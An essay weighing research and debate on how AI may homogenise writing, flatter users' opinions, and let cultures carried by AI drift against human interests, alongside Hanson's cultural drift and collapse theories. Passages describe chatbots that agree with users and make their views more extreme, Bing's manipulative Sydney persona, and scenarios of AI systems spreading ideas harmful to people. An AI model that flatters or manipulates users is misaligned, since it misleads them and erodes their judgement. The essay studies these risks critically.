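| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions reduced variety, measured as one minus this score, by about 6 per cent among native speakers and 9 per cent among non-native speakers. People who kept to their own ideas lost little variety, though their explanations did become more alike. When Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, AI help with the explanation alone reduced variety about as much as AI suggestions for the whole answer.

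Non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when they worked without AI, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas. This is only weak evidence that AI removes what people from different backgrounds contribute, because a direct test did not show that AI affected the two groups differently.

Writers also have a reason to accept AI suggestions, even though the suggestions make their metaphors less varied as a group. Independent judges who did not know which writers had used AI generally rated the metaphors as more creative when AI had suggested them. Similarly, each resident who left the weekly gathering gained a little but left the others worse off. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language may be an exception. Their ratings improved and their metaphors tended to be more varied, although the evidence on variety is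 only suggestive.

A culture that left the writing entirely to such models would probably lose more. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate the participants, using each person's age, education, first language and other details. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced about 75 per cent as much variety as people writing without AI. Making the models' word choices more random increased variety up to a point, but only GPT-4o mini got past that point, and by then one in seven of its words was gibberish. Stronger models have come out since, and a novelist who works with one for months may get more varied results than a single request for a metaphor produces.

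AI can also pull writers towards one culture. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal and two colleagues at Cornell University published an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. When an AI system suggested words as they typed, the Indians' writing moved towards American styles. The system tended to suggest pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. The Indians accepted more of its suggestions than the Americans did (25 per cent against 19 per cent) but saved less time, partly because they had to correct more of what they accepted. A change like this would make Indian and American culture more alike because Indians would lose some of their own.

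Evidence from larger collections of writing also points to a loss of variety in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which AI made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. A society can probably tolerate some sameness in its emails, but a narrowing of ideas would matter more. Nobody knows whether a loss of 6 or 9 per cent in one sitting grows as people build on one another's AI-assisted work, or whether they get bored and look for something different.

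### Do chatbots correct people or agree with them?

Opinions could also converge because chatbots give everyone the same accurate facts, which would help a society that has trouble agreeing on them. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a version of GPT-4 reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory they chose by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect was still present two months later. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, and outside the study people can choose a chatbot that does not do this.

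In three experiments in 2025 with a total of more than 3,000 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short political conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect, but people preferred the agreeable one. This fits the earlier finding that leading models endorse users' actions much more often than human advisers would.

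Whether chatbots give people common facts depends largely on what developers train them to do, and on whether users leave when a chatbot disagrees with them. A chatbot that tells everyone the same thing about vaccines could provide some of the shared information that national news broadcasts once did. If developers compete by making chatbots that agree with their users, people could all rely on the same few products and still believe different things.

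### Similar stories, watched separately

Culture can fragment and become more alike at the same time. In the town from the opening picture, every resident watches a different series, but if one model writes them all, the characters and plots may be much the same. Residents would lose the conversation about last night's episode without getting more variety in return. They could still talk about the genre, as people who have read different detective novels can, but they couldn't debate who committed the murder in a particular story.

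AI is already making writing measurably more similar, while few people yet regularly watch series made for them alone. People's desire for shared experiences may also limit fragmentation, as it seems to have done with the Super Bowl's audience.

The extreme versions of the two fears conflict, however. If AI made everyone's opinions alike, no homeschoolers in the year 3000 would hold beliefs that the rest of the world rejects. Both fears could come true only if people grew more alike in some ways and less alike in others, for instance if they wrote in the same style while chatbots told each of them that their differing opinions were right. The differences between American liberals and conservatives were already changing unevenly before today's chatbots. Between 1994 and 2009, their answers to questions about religion, marriage and government moved further apart, but they became no easier to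 tell apart by what they watched and bought.

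## Can a culture turn against the people who carry it?

A town could keep its shared culture and social bonds and still hold beliefs that ruin it. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks harmful beliefs have stayed within limits because they needed living people to carry them, and that AI could remove those limits. The economist Robin Hanson thinks rich societies began to lose a similar protection more than a century ago, as they became peaceful, wealthy and similar to one another.

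### How a recipe evolves

Both arguments treat culture as something that evolves. *Machine Culture* (2023) explains that culture has the three features Darwin's theory needs. Ideas and practices vary, people pass them on, and some spread more than others.

In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit (2026) illustrates cultural selection with Black Forest cake. Cooks make the cake in many ways and copy one another's recipes. Some versions spread further because they taste better or use local ingredients, and perhaps now because they look good on Instagram. After enough copying, the usual recipe may differ a lot from the original without anyone having planned it. Selection favours whatever cooks copy, which need not be what tastes best.

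Kulveit also points out three limits on cake recipes that people rarely notice: none is millions of words long, none uses the notation of quantum field theory, and none kills the cook. Recipes like that could not spread because people have always had to remember recipes and cook from them. Software that passed recipes to other software could handle the length and the notation, and it could keep spreading a recipe that killed the cook.

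His example of a recipe that software helped to spread is harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI began telling people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce, advice that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. Human cooks would never have settled on that recipe. But people passed the story around because they could see the advice was absurd, so the episode also shows people catching a machine's mistake.

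### Why harmful ideas have had limits

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues divide ideas and practices roughly into partners and parasites. Partners, such as craft skills, money and ways of settling disputes, spread mostly because they help the people who adopt them. Parasites spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by force. Until now both kinds have needed people to carry them, and a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost to rivals.

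They compare this to biological evolution, which is not directed at the welfare of animals. But an animal that starves or bleeds to death leaves few descendants, so evolution has produced animals that enjoy food and avoid injury. Competition between communities has similarly favoured cultures that keep people alive and able to cooperate. People also steer culture on purpose, through teaching and criticism.

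Competition between societies has always been a weak protection against harmful beliefs, because it removes a belief only when the harm is large and falls on the community that holds it. A reader commenting on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* notes that poisonous "immortality elixirs" survived in China for centuries, while handwashing became common only recently. An elixir that slowly poisons a few rich men does not weaken a society enough for its neighbours to replace it. Kulveit accepts that ideologies can also last for a long time if they direct their harm at outsiders.

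Other things also weakened the protection before AI did. *The Great Disembedding* argues that ideas once flourished only if they helped the tribe that held them, and that this link had already broken. A printed book, for instance, can outlast a community that its ideas have ruined and find new readers elsewhere, though it still depends on people to read it.

### What changes when AI makes, carries and consumes culture

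Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over every role that people play in culture, including creating works and being influenced by them, which a printing press could not do. The effect depends on the role. If AI only writes songs, listeners still decide which ones succeed. If it also chooses what people hear, a song's success depends partly on how easily AI systems can process and repeat it. If AI systems become a large part of the audience, an idea could spread without any human liking it. Human artists might then cater to AI audiences, much as video-makers already cater to recommendation algorithms.

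Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern that AI reproduces easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotional and occasionally manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so Sydney became part of the text that later models learned from. A few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. But companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this, so people could still act against a pattern they disliked.

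They also worry that new kinds of manipulation could appear faster than people learn to resist them, even if AI systems keep trying to please people. Software can test many versions of a story or slogan and keep those that hold attention best, which could produce more addictive entertainment and more persuasive conspiracy theories. Societies took years to learn to recognise spam, online radicalisation and crude propaganda bots. Suppose it takes ten years to learn to resist each new kind of manipulation. People would face an unfamiliar kind about half the time if a new one appeared every 20 years, but about ten at once if a new one appeared every year.

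In the milder outcome, AI systems make most entertainment and teaching material, while human artists work for small audiences or direct machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America. In the more extreme outcomes, culture changes too fast for people to understand or benefit from it, or AI systems use people as resources in ideological struggles that those people barely understand. An ideology hostile to all humans would normally run out of followers, but it could last if most of its followers were machines. Nobody has observed anything like this, so the case for it rests on this reasoning about followers.

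### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit tests that reasoning on a real disaster. In 1856, in what is now South Africa, a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse reported a prophecy that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. About 85 per cent of Xhosa men obeyed. They killed some 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved to death. In Kulveit's account, the belief destroyed the community that held it and then died out.

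*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, by Peires, traces the form of the movement to an epidemic of lungsickness that killed more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle from 1854. Many Xhosa believed that witchcraft had contaminated the sick animals, and that they had to slaughter them to protect the pure new cattle that would soon rise. The historian JJ Klaas argues in eNCA's *Colonial narratives* that the killing was also an attempt to stop the disease. Vets still slaughter infected herds to do this, but that motive would not explain why people also destroyed their grain. The colonial government then used the resulting famine to take most of the Xhosa's land, so the prophecy was not the only cause of their ruin.

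The Xhosa did not die out either. One of Kulveit's readers points out that there are more than nine million of them today. Enough people survived to hold the belief, so it more probably lost its following because the promised day came and the dead did not rise.

This matters for Kulveit's argument because people may abandon a harmful belief once they see it fail, long before it kills everyone who holds it. Another reader observes that people can watch what happens to the first groups to adopt an idea. Watching them offers little protection if everyone adopts the idea at once, or if the harm arrives a generation later. A belief that machines should inherit the Earth could spread before its harm appears, since its early followers might live very comfortably.

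### A disease that changes hosts

Kulveit compares harmful ideas to infections. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly has little time to reach new ones, which he thinks is why Ebola has spread less than COVID. The same limit would apply to ideas. In a made-up example, each believer in a harmless idea wins one convert every ten years for 40 years, or four in total, so the idea spreads. Believers in a far more infectious idea each win converts at a rate of one a year, but the idea kills them after six months. Each wins only half a convert on average, so the idea dies out.

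The limit doesn't apply when a germ lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another. The germ can then be extremely deadly to the second species, because it doesn't depend on that species for its own survival. If AI systems passed the deadly idea among themselves, and each copy produced two more before someone deleted it, the idea would keep spreading however many people it killed. Kulveit concludes that a culture carried mainly by AI systems could be "arbitrarily bad for humans".

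He thinks mass suicide is less likely than a more ordinary kind of parasite, an idea that leads people to spend their money and effort on having AI spread it. One of his readers suggests that this has begun with "spiralism", a very small movement whose devotees circulate AI-written material online and have opposed the retirement of OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

The comparison depends on two conditions that hold only partly today. First, AI systems must pass ideas to one another. One reader notes that a chatbot that only talks to separate users might persuade one of them of something terrible, but the idea could not develop over many generations of AI. Ideas can pass slowly between systems through the training loop behind Sydney, and could pass faster among groups of AI agents that work together. Second, AI systems must be able to survive without people. Another reader points out that humans still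 maintain the hardware and make the replacement parts, so if an idea killed large numbers of its human believers, the AI systems carrying it would eventually shut down too. But this would not stop an idea that only made people poorer or less free.

### Hostile or merely indifferent?

The reader who mentioned the Xhosa population also thinks Kulveit's argument proves too much. Most ideas can spread without any Xhosa believers. If ideas became harmful to every group they could spread without, world culture should by now be as dangerous as possible to the Xhosa, and it isn't.

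This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such ideas must become deadly, but a weaker one to Kulveit's claim that they could. The Xhosa also have a protection that humans as a whole might lack. They need the same food, water and air as everyone else, so a practice that poisoned them would usually poison its other followers too. A practice that ruined the harvest would not directly harm AI systems that followed it, because they do not eat.

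A second reader asks why ideas that no longer need people should be hostile to them instead of indifferent. The infection model supports this doubt. If AI systems copy ideas equally often whether they help people, harm them or do neither, all three kinds will spread equally well. No longer needing people removes a limit on how much harm an idea can do, but the idea would gain an advantage from exploiting people only if they had something that helped it spread, such as money, votes or control of computers. Kulveit's parasites would therefore do best while people still had plenty of these resources.

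Indifference could still be dangerous. Most random changes to a society's rules would probably make life in it worse, just as most random changes to a recipe make the cake worse. But AI culture would not start from a random point, because developers train models on human writing and try to give them acceptable values. One reader expects AI systems to preserve those values deliberately, which would be easier for them than for humans. If that is right, most of the problem is giving AI good values in the first place.

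Readers also asked what would happen, and Kulveit listed several possibilities. People might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs and give their property to these systems. They might merge with machines that end up controlling them, or retreat into artificial pleasure. Cultures shaped by AI might gradually restrict human freedom in the name of preventing harm, or a movement that claimed to have solved morality might ask people to make sacrifices for pointless projects.

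A reader who lives in Belgium accepts that such things could happen under a working democracy, where the police still protect his savings and elections still take place. But he does not think they would be a special kind of crisis. He imagines a future in which people own whole star systems. Amy leaves most of her wealth to a digital copy of herself, which keeps altering itself until she would have rejected everything it wants. Bob settles his stars with happy, ordinary people. Charles does the same, but arranges his stars to support a hundred times as many. By this reader's reckoning, Bob's lack of ambition wastes 99 times as much as Amy's mistake.

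His calculation assumes that a future is better in proportion to the number of happy people in it, which many would dispute. It also assumes that others choose differently from Amy. If the same culture led Bob and Charles to copy her, nobody would be left to settle the stars with people.

### Would votes and money protect people?

Tom Davidson, another writer on AI risk, thinks people could control culture through what they buy. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he accepts that groups promoting human extinction would no longer be self-defeating if machines did their work. But he expects humans to own enormous wealth and keep their strong survival instinct, so they would refuse to pay for a culture that threatened them and would prefer AI systems whose dealings with other AI systems did people no harm.

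Kulveit replies that culture helps determine what people want to buy. Wealth and votes let people get what they want, but don't protect them if a harmful idea has changed what they want. As he puts it, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle." He is probably right, since about 85 per cent of Xhosa men took part.

Some of Kulveit's critics think this would require AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. Kulveit disagrees and cites the philosopher William MacAskill. He does not consider MacAskill extraordinarily persuasive, yet MacAskill helped develop a set of ideas that led many people to devote money and careers to helping others. AI systems that developed a culture together could presumably do at least as well. The example is fair, but MacAskill's ideas took years of public argument to spread, during which critics could object and anyone could decline to join.

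Kulveit has shown that wealth and votes are not enough, but they would be useless only if nearly everyone came to want the same harmful thing. A minority of Xhosa refused to kill their cattle, but being right did them little good at the time because Nongqawuse blamed them when the prophecy failed. A minority with secure property and the freedom to speak could do more by keeping another way of life going until others saw the need for it.

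Fragmentation could give people some protection. One of Kulveit's readers expects AI to split culture into smaller audiences, making a mass movement like the cattle-killing less likely, although small committed groups could still do damage. AI could also help people resist manipulation. Another reader compares the threat to social media, where platforms spread ideas whether or not they do users any good, and thinks that mild harm is likely but catastrophe is not. He guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind is perhaps 10 per cent if people have capable AI advisers that are loyal to them, and considers disaster likely if they don't.

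### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, thinks cultures can go badly wrong even when machines play no part, a process he calls cultural drift. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car on a winding road. The driver stays on the road if she can see well, steer quickly and keep her speed down, and crashes if enough of these get worse. Likewise, a culture stays workable only if people try enough different ways of living and failing ways disappear faster than new problems arise.

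He argues that the four relevant conditions were favourable three centuries ago, although life was hard, and that all of them have since worsened.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, under one global elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease destroyed cultures that worked badly | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates act slowly |
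| Change in surroundings | The population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
| Change within cultures | People tried to live as their parents had | Activists and youth movements set out to change norms |

Cultural variety matters because separate cultures are unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each culture has a 50% chance of drifting into something fatal over a few centuries. With only one culture in the world, the chance of total failure is also 50%. With ten that change independently, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a thousand, and any that survive can settle the places the others leave empty.

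In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson explains that he worries about a lack of variety in the parts of culture that affect whether a society lasts, even though people can choose among many foods, films and religions. Fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* argue about films but marry, work and bring up children in much the same way, so their ways of life will succeed or fail together. Giving every viewer a different series would add only this shallow kind of variety, which wouldn't solve Hanson's problem.

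Rapid progress in technology does not reassure Hanson either. One family can try a new phone without anyone's permission, so good phones spread quickly. It is much harder for one family to change what everyone expects of parents. Hanson compares this to a company that requires all its staff to document their work in a certain way. No employee can test a different rule, so bad rules disappear only when better-run companies win. Norms that a whole society enforces likewise improve mainly through competition between societies, and he thinks little of this competition remains.

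Norms may therefore drift at random or slide back towards older human habits. *Our Big Oops* lists likely signs of this: falling fertility, rising mental illness and drug addiction, tangled laws, and overspending on education and medicine. *What If Culture Is Unstable?*, a shorter version of the theory, adds the assumption that most possible cultures work badly, so a culture that drifts far enough will begin to collapse.

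The theory is coherent, but Hanson's evidence is thin. His evidence for one global elite culture is largely that the ambitious people he meets around the world all behave alike. The trends he lists may have separate causes, and someone who thinks modern medicine is worth its cost will not see high spending on it as a failure. Nichols and his co-authors also warn that researchers on cultural evolution use basic terms such as "culture" in ways that are hard to test, and that the field's relation to biology remains unclear. Hanson's theory and Kulveit's comparison with disease both rely on that relation.

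### What would drift lead to?

Hanson expects something like the fall of Rome. In his forecast, world population peaks and shrinks, the economy follows, and innovation nearly stops. Societies then become less liberal because they no longer see openness as the way to keep up with successful rivals. Over several centuries, small religious groups with large families replace the shrinking majority, as he thinks the early Christians did in the Roman Empire. His main examples of such groups today are the Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of technology, and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews.

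There are about 400,000 Amish, and Hanson says their numbers double every 20 years. At that rate they would number about 400 million in two centuries and equal today's world population in a little under three. But few groups grow at a steady rate for so long, and some Amish children leave. Hanson replies that those who leave now are joining a large and attractive civilisation, which will no longer be there once it has declined. He expects that if the new majority became rich and peaceful, it would drift and decline too.

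Hanson's forecast is also weak on innovation. He relies on economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people producing them. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, his interviewer notes that Charles Jones, the economist who developed one of these models, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, thinks that universities and other institutions have made progress less dependent on numbers. He would worry about a world of 100,000 people, far fewer than Hanson ever predicts. AI could also make up for having fewer scientists. Hanson has doubted that cheap human-level AI will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he allows, but his interviewer considers this too pessimistic, given recent progress.

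Even if Hanson's forecast is right, the decline might not be a disaster for humanity. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If a liberal society dies out and the Amish replace it, selection is working again, as Hanson says it should. The losses he names, such as free inquiry and liberal values, matter mainly to people who already value them. Hanson said in a 2024 talk that the outcome is "not existential". In Bostrom's terms, it would be endurable as long as people could later recover what they had lost.

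A maladaptive habit is therefore not necessarily bad, just as low fitness was not necessarily bad in Miller's argument. Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive habits disappear, so anyone who wants their values to last must combine them with habits that survive. This is sound advice for someone who wants that, but it does not show that surviving habits are good. The peasant cultures of 1700 often survived while their members went hungry and died young.

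A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complains that Hanson uses "adaptive" both for a culture that spreads well and for one that helps its members survive and have children. Kulveit's parasites would be very adaptive in the first sense but could be disastrous for the people who carry them.

### Is fragmentation a remedy?

People who fear the loss of common culture usually want a society to have more in common, but Hanson wants more deep differences. He thinks splitting the world into many small, closed groups would help, though it would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. In his view, the AI-assisted homeschoolers of the year 3000 would add useful variety if they also lived by different norms. Trust between groups might fall, but one group's mistake would be less likely to ruin the others.

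Work on AI and creativity supports part of his concern about variety. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model to study when reliance on AI-generated content could reduce variety and new ideas so much that culture stops building on itself properly, which it calls "cultural collapse". It compares AI that complements human work with AI that replaces it and, as its title indicates, presents competition between groups as a safeguard.

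Hanson's interviewer struggled to find a way to restore variety that people would accept. Governments could support unusual communities, but their children would join the majority unless the communities were very closed. Closed communities often look like cults, which few voters want to fund. Hanson would also consider letting profit-seeking firms run governments and bring up children, because competing firms would try different methods and drop those that failed. He admits most people hate the idea. A revival of war, poverty and disease would also strengthen selection, but at what he calls "obviously severe costs".

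His more hopeful suggestion is to let markets shape the cultures of AI systems. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that companies could copy digital minds so quickly that the minds' wages would fall to the minimum needed to keep them running. Badly adapted AI cultures would then fail as quickly as peasant cultures once did. He is less sure that there would be many different AI cultures, since easy communication could make them more alike. He also worries that efforts to keep AI in line with human values would stop it from developing cultures of its own, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work.

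Kulveit fears almost exactly what Hanson hopes for here. They agree that competition helped keep past cultures workable. But it worked in people's favour because every competing culture was made up of people. A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asks why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson's plan might produce a culture that never drifts, but it gives no reason to expect that the culture would still include people.

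## Do societies with weak bonds collapse?

Hanson compares the decline he expects to the fall of Rome. The idea that great powers fall when their members stop cooperating dates back at least to 1377, when the North African statesman Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on it. *Excerpt from the Muqaddimah* describes dynasties that rise through *asabiyah*, or group feeling, the solidarity of kinsmen who will fight for one another. Once in power, the family grows used to luxury. The ruler comes to fear his relatives, kills or humiliates them, and relies instead on followers and soldiers whose loyalty he has to buy. He raises taxes to pay them, distant provinces break away, and eventually a tougher group from outside takes over and starts the same decline.

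This theory supports the modern worry less than it seems to, because the group feeling it describes belongs to a ruling clan and its army and has little to do with the bonds among their subjects. When a dynasty falls, another replaces it, so farming, trade and learning can continue. Ibn Khaldun also describes dynasties that last long after losing their group feeling, because their subjects have forgotten any other way of life and hired soldiers are enough to rule them.

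Peter Turchin, a biologist turned theorist of history, revived the idea. He defines asabiya as a group's capacity to act together, and argues that it grows on frontiers between very different peoples, where groups that cannot cooperate do not last. Econlib lists the Mongols, the Muscovites and the settlers of North America among his examples. Turchin recognises that the explanation becomes circular if the only evidence of a group's cohesion is that it won. Hanson, in *Cycles of War & Empire*, accepts that empires tend to start from cohesive frontier groups, but adds that cohesion at an empire's core changes slowly. If luxury takes centuries to weaken cohesion, a few decades of better home entertainment may do little, unless AI works much faster than earlier luxuries did.

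In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter attributed collapse to diminishing returns rather than to a loss of cohesion. He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies, canals and rules, and that each addition tends to bring a smaller benefit than the one before. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. When it had no rich neighbours left to conquer, it still had to pay to defend long frontiers, so emperors raised taxes and put less silver in the coins. A society in that position has no reserves when the next invasion or drought comes, and its people may be better off letting the system collapse. Citizens who pay more and receive less will probably also trust their rulers less, but Tainter treats that distrust as a symptom of diminishing returns. On his account, AI that made administration much cheaper could make a society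 safer even if it made people lonelier.

### What Turchin's index measures

Turchin's best-known forecast rests on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain revolutions. A surplus of workers holds down wages, and the gains go to the rich, who multiply until there are too many ambitious people for the available positions. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out how he turned the theory into an index of political stress, Ψ:

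Ψ = popular distress × elite competition × state weakness

Popular distress rises when wages fall relative to GDP per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when elites become more numerous relative to government jobs, or when their average income falls relative to GDP per person. The last term is

state weakness = (national debt ÷ GDP) × (1 − *T*)

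where *T* is the share of people who trust the government.

Only *T* relates to social cohesion, and it measures trust in the federal government, not among neighbours. If *T* fell from 40 to 20 per cent, 1 − *T* would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the index would rise by a third. If relative wages fell by a quarter, the index would rise by the same amount through the first term alone. The index doesn't include friendships, clubs or shared stories, so even if its predictions were always right, they would not show that losing these things is dangerous.

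In 2010 Turchin used the index to forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Demonstrations and riots had been declining for decades, so his forecast went against the trend. Turchin and Korotayev later checked it against an archive of events compiled largely from newspapers. They found that demonstrations and riots both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and that the pattern in Britain was much the same.

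Turchin deserves credit for the forecast, but a rise in protest is far less serious than collapse. After 2010, peaceful American demonstrations outnumbered riots five to one, and a march takes organisation and some trust. Protest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which Turchin had no full model. The pressures he describes could have caused the rise, but so could the financial crisis of 2008 or the spread of social media.

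Reviewers are divided about Turchin's wider theory. Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, dismisses the analysis in his book *End Times* as banal. Goldstone blames such reactions on simplifications made for a popular audience, which he thinks hide decades of research. The charge of cherry-picking is more serious, since anyone with enough historical statistics can find some that rise and fall together. Turchin, in *Why Theory Is Important*, replies that his critic Scott Alexander skipped the mathematical chapters that explain which trends the theory predicts. This answers the charge only if the theory determined in advance which data to use.

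Historians have also objected to Seshat, the database of past societies that Turchin helped to found. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, compared its entries on religion in 12 early Chinese states with entries by experts and found that fewer than a third agreed. For one Chinese region, research assistants had produced 110 entries from only 16 separate observations by copying them forward across the centuries. Whitehouse, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, defended the data. *Nature* retracted Whitehouse et al. (2019) in 2021, after other researchers showed that its result depended on how it treated missing evidence. These errors concern gods and rituals, not American wages or riots, but they show how much judgement goes into a number for an ancient society. Few historians have joined the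 argument. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, looked up the 20 most recent works citing one of Turchin's main books and found only one history paper.

A later study that Turchin co-authored provides evidence against any simple path from crisis to ruin. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compared 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age and found that their consequences were largely unpredictable. In an earlier version of the analysis, about half the crises involved civil war, but only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse.

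Complexity Science Hub's *When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable* describes four societies that responded to similar pressures with reform, including England in the time of the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote, and Russia when it freed the serfs. In each case, many powerful people accepted losses early, and the state could make the reforms last. All four had also recently gained territory, which gave them resources that a shrinking society would lack. Russia's reforms only delayed revolution, which came about half a century later.

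### The theory applied to AI

A series of forum posts from 2022 updates the cohesion theory. It argues that software designed to hold attention spreads "wedge issues", quarrels that split a country into camps, and that governments and foreign rivals will use the same tools to do this deliberately. As solidarity weakens, the country becomes more likely to suffer hyperinflation, civil war or a fall in life expectancy below 65, any of which the author counts as collapse. He put the chance of this happening to the United States or large parts of the West by 2033 at 31 per cent. He put it at 92 per cent by 2070 if nobody corrected the objectives of such software, even without human-level AI.

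The series gives no calculation for these numbers, and some of the supporting history is weak. It credits Ibn Khaldun with the claim that empires last about 250 years, but the figure comes from the twentieth-century British general John Glubb. Ibn Khaldun said dynasties last three generations of 40 years each. The list of hyperinflations includes Germany in 1923, which stabilised its currency within months, and Poland in 1989, which then grew for decades. The series also treats the fall in American life expectancy to about 76 years in 2021 as a bad sign, but life expectancy has since recovered to about 79.

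The series is more useful on what makes a product divisive. The author, who had worked for both kinds of company, contrasts social media firms, which tune their sites to keep people on them, with search companies, which count a visit as successful when someone quickly finds a link and leaves. If he is right, the damage comes from what companies choose to measure, so social media firms could choose differently, and companies building AI assistants could follow either model.

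### Pandemics, heatwaves and earthquakes

A society with weak bonds might function well enough until a crisis. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, report that similar environmental shocks led to unrest or collapse in some societies but not in others, depending on their existing culture, politics and economy. *Social science perspectives on drivers of and responses to global climate change* links past collapses to the loss of the social capital that makes people accept collective measures. But it also lists other things that helped societies adapt, including food stores, varied crops and the freedom to move, so a society with enough stored food, for example, can survive considerable mistrust.

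COVID-19 let researchers compare how nearly every country fared against the same threat. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for factors such as climate and income and found fewer infections where more people trusted one another or their government. Official scores for pandemic preparedness had almost no predictive value. If the link with trust were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40 per cent of the world's infections up to September 2021, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent.

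It is a large assumption that the link is causal. Trusting countries also tend to have honest officials, good sick pay and homes with few people in each room, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Comparing places within one country removes some of these differences. Alina Bartscher and four co-authors did this in seven European countries and found that areas with one standard deviation more social capital had 12 to 32 per cent fewer Covid-19 cases by mid-May 2020. But they measured social capital mainly by voter turnout, and people who vote may also be more likely to have jobs they can do from home.

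Close ties can also spread disease. The Shincheonji Church, a close-knit religious group, accounted for more than half of South Korea's confirmed COVID-19 cases in mid-March 2020.

A society can fail to control a disease without collapsing. Peru, where fewer than one person in ten says most people can be trusted, had the highest recorded COVID-19 death rate of any country, about six deaths for every thousand people. In November 2020 it had three presidents in little more than a week. Yet the Peruvian state survived and held elections five months later.

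Local disasters show more closely what neighbours do for one another. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared deaths from Chicago's 1995 heatwave in two neighbouring areas, both poor and mostly Black. In Englewood, which had lost most of its shops and many of its residents, 33 people in every 100,000 died. The rate was 3 in Auburn Gresham, where people still went out to shops and church groups and knew who might need checking on. When Christopher Browning and his colleagues tested this explanation across the city, they found more deaths where shopping streets were decaying, but no link between deaths and survey measures of how much neighbours interacted. Perhaps having shops to walk to protected older people, whether or not they had many friends.

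The political scientist Daniel Aldrich studied how nearly 40 Tokyo neighbourhoods recovered in the decade after the 1923 earthquake. He found that social capital, which he measured by voting and political demonstrations, was a better predictor of population recovery than damage or local wealth. This measure is indirect, as were those used in Europe during the pandemic. It is also uncertain how much help from neighbours matters when a disaster covers a continent and everyone needs help at once.

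### Who fights a civil war?

According to the forum series, civil war comes when a nation's cohesion is low but two or more groups inside it are each tightly bound. The residents of the town in the opening picture stay at home, each with a different show and a different companion. If they won't go out to sing in a choir, they are unlikely to join a militia. A country divided into two armed camps is in much more danger than one divided into 50 million private audiences. On this account, the growing distance between American liberals' and conservatives' attitudes is more worrying than personalised television.

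Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian movements draw on isolated people who have lost their place in the world. The political scientist Shanker Satyanath and the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth tested ideas like this by counting the clubs in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s, including choirs, bowling clubs and animal breeders' societies. They found that people joined the Nazi party faster in towns with more clubs per head, by about 15 per cent for each standard deviation increase. Members seem to have recruited one another through their clubs, so isolated people might have been harder to reach even if they were easier to persuade. The link was weaker in German states with stable governments, so clubs alone did not lead to Nazism.

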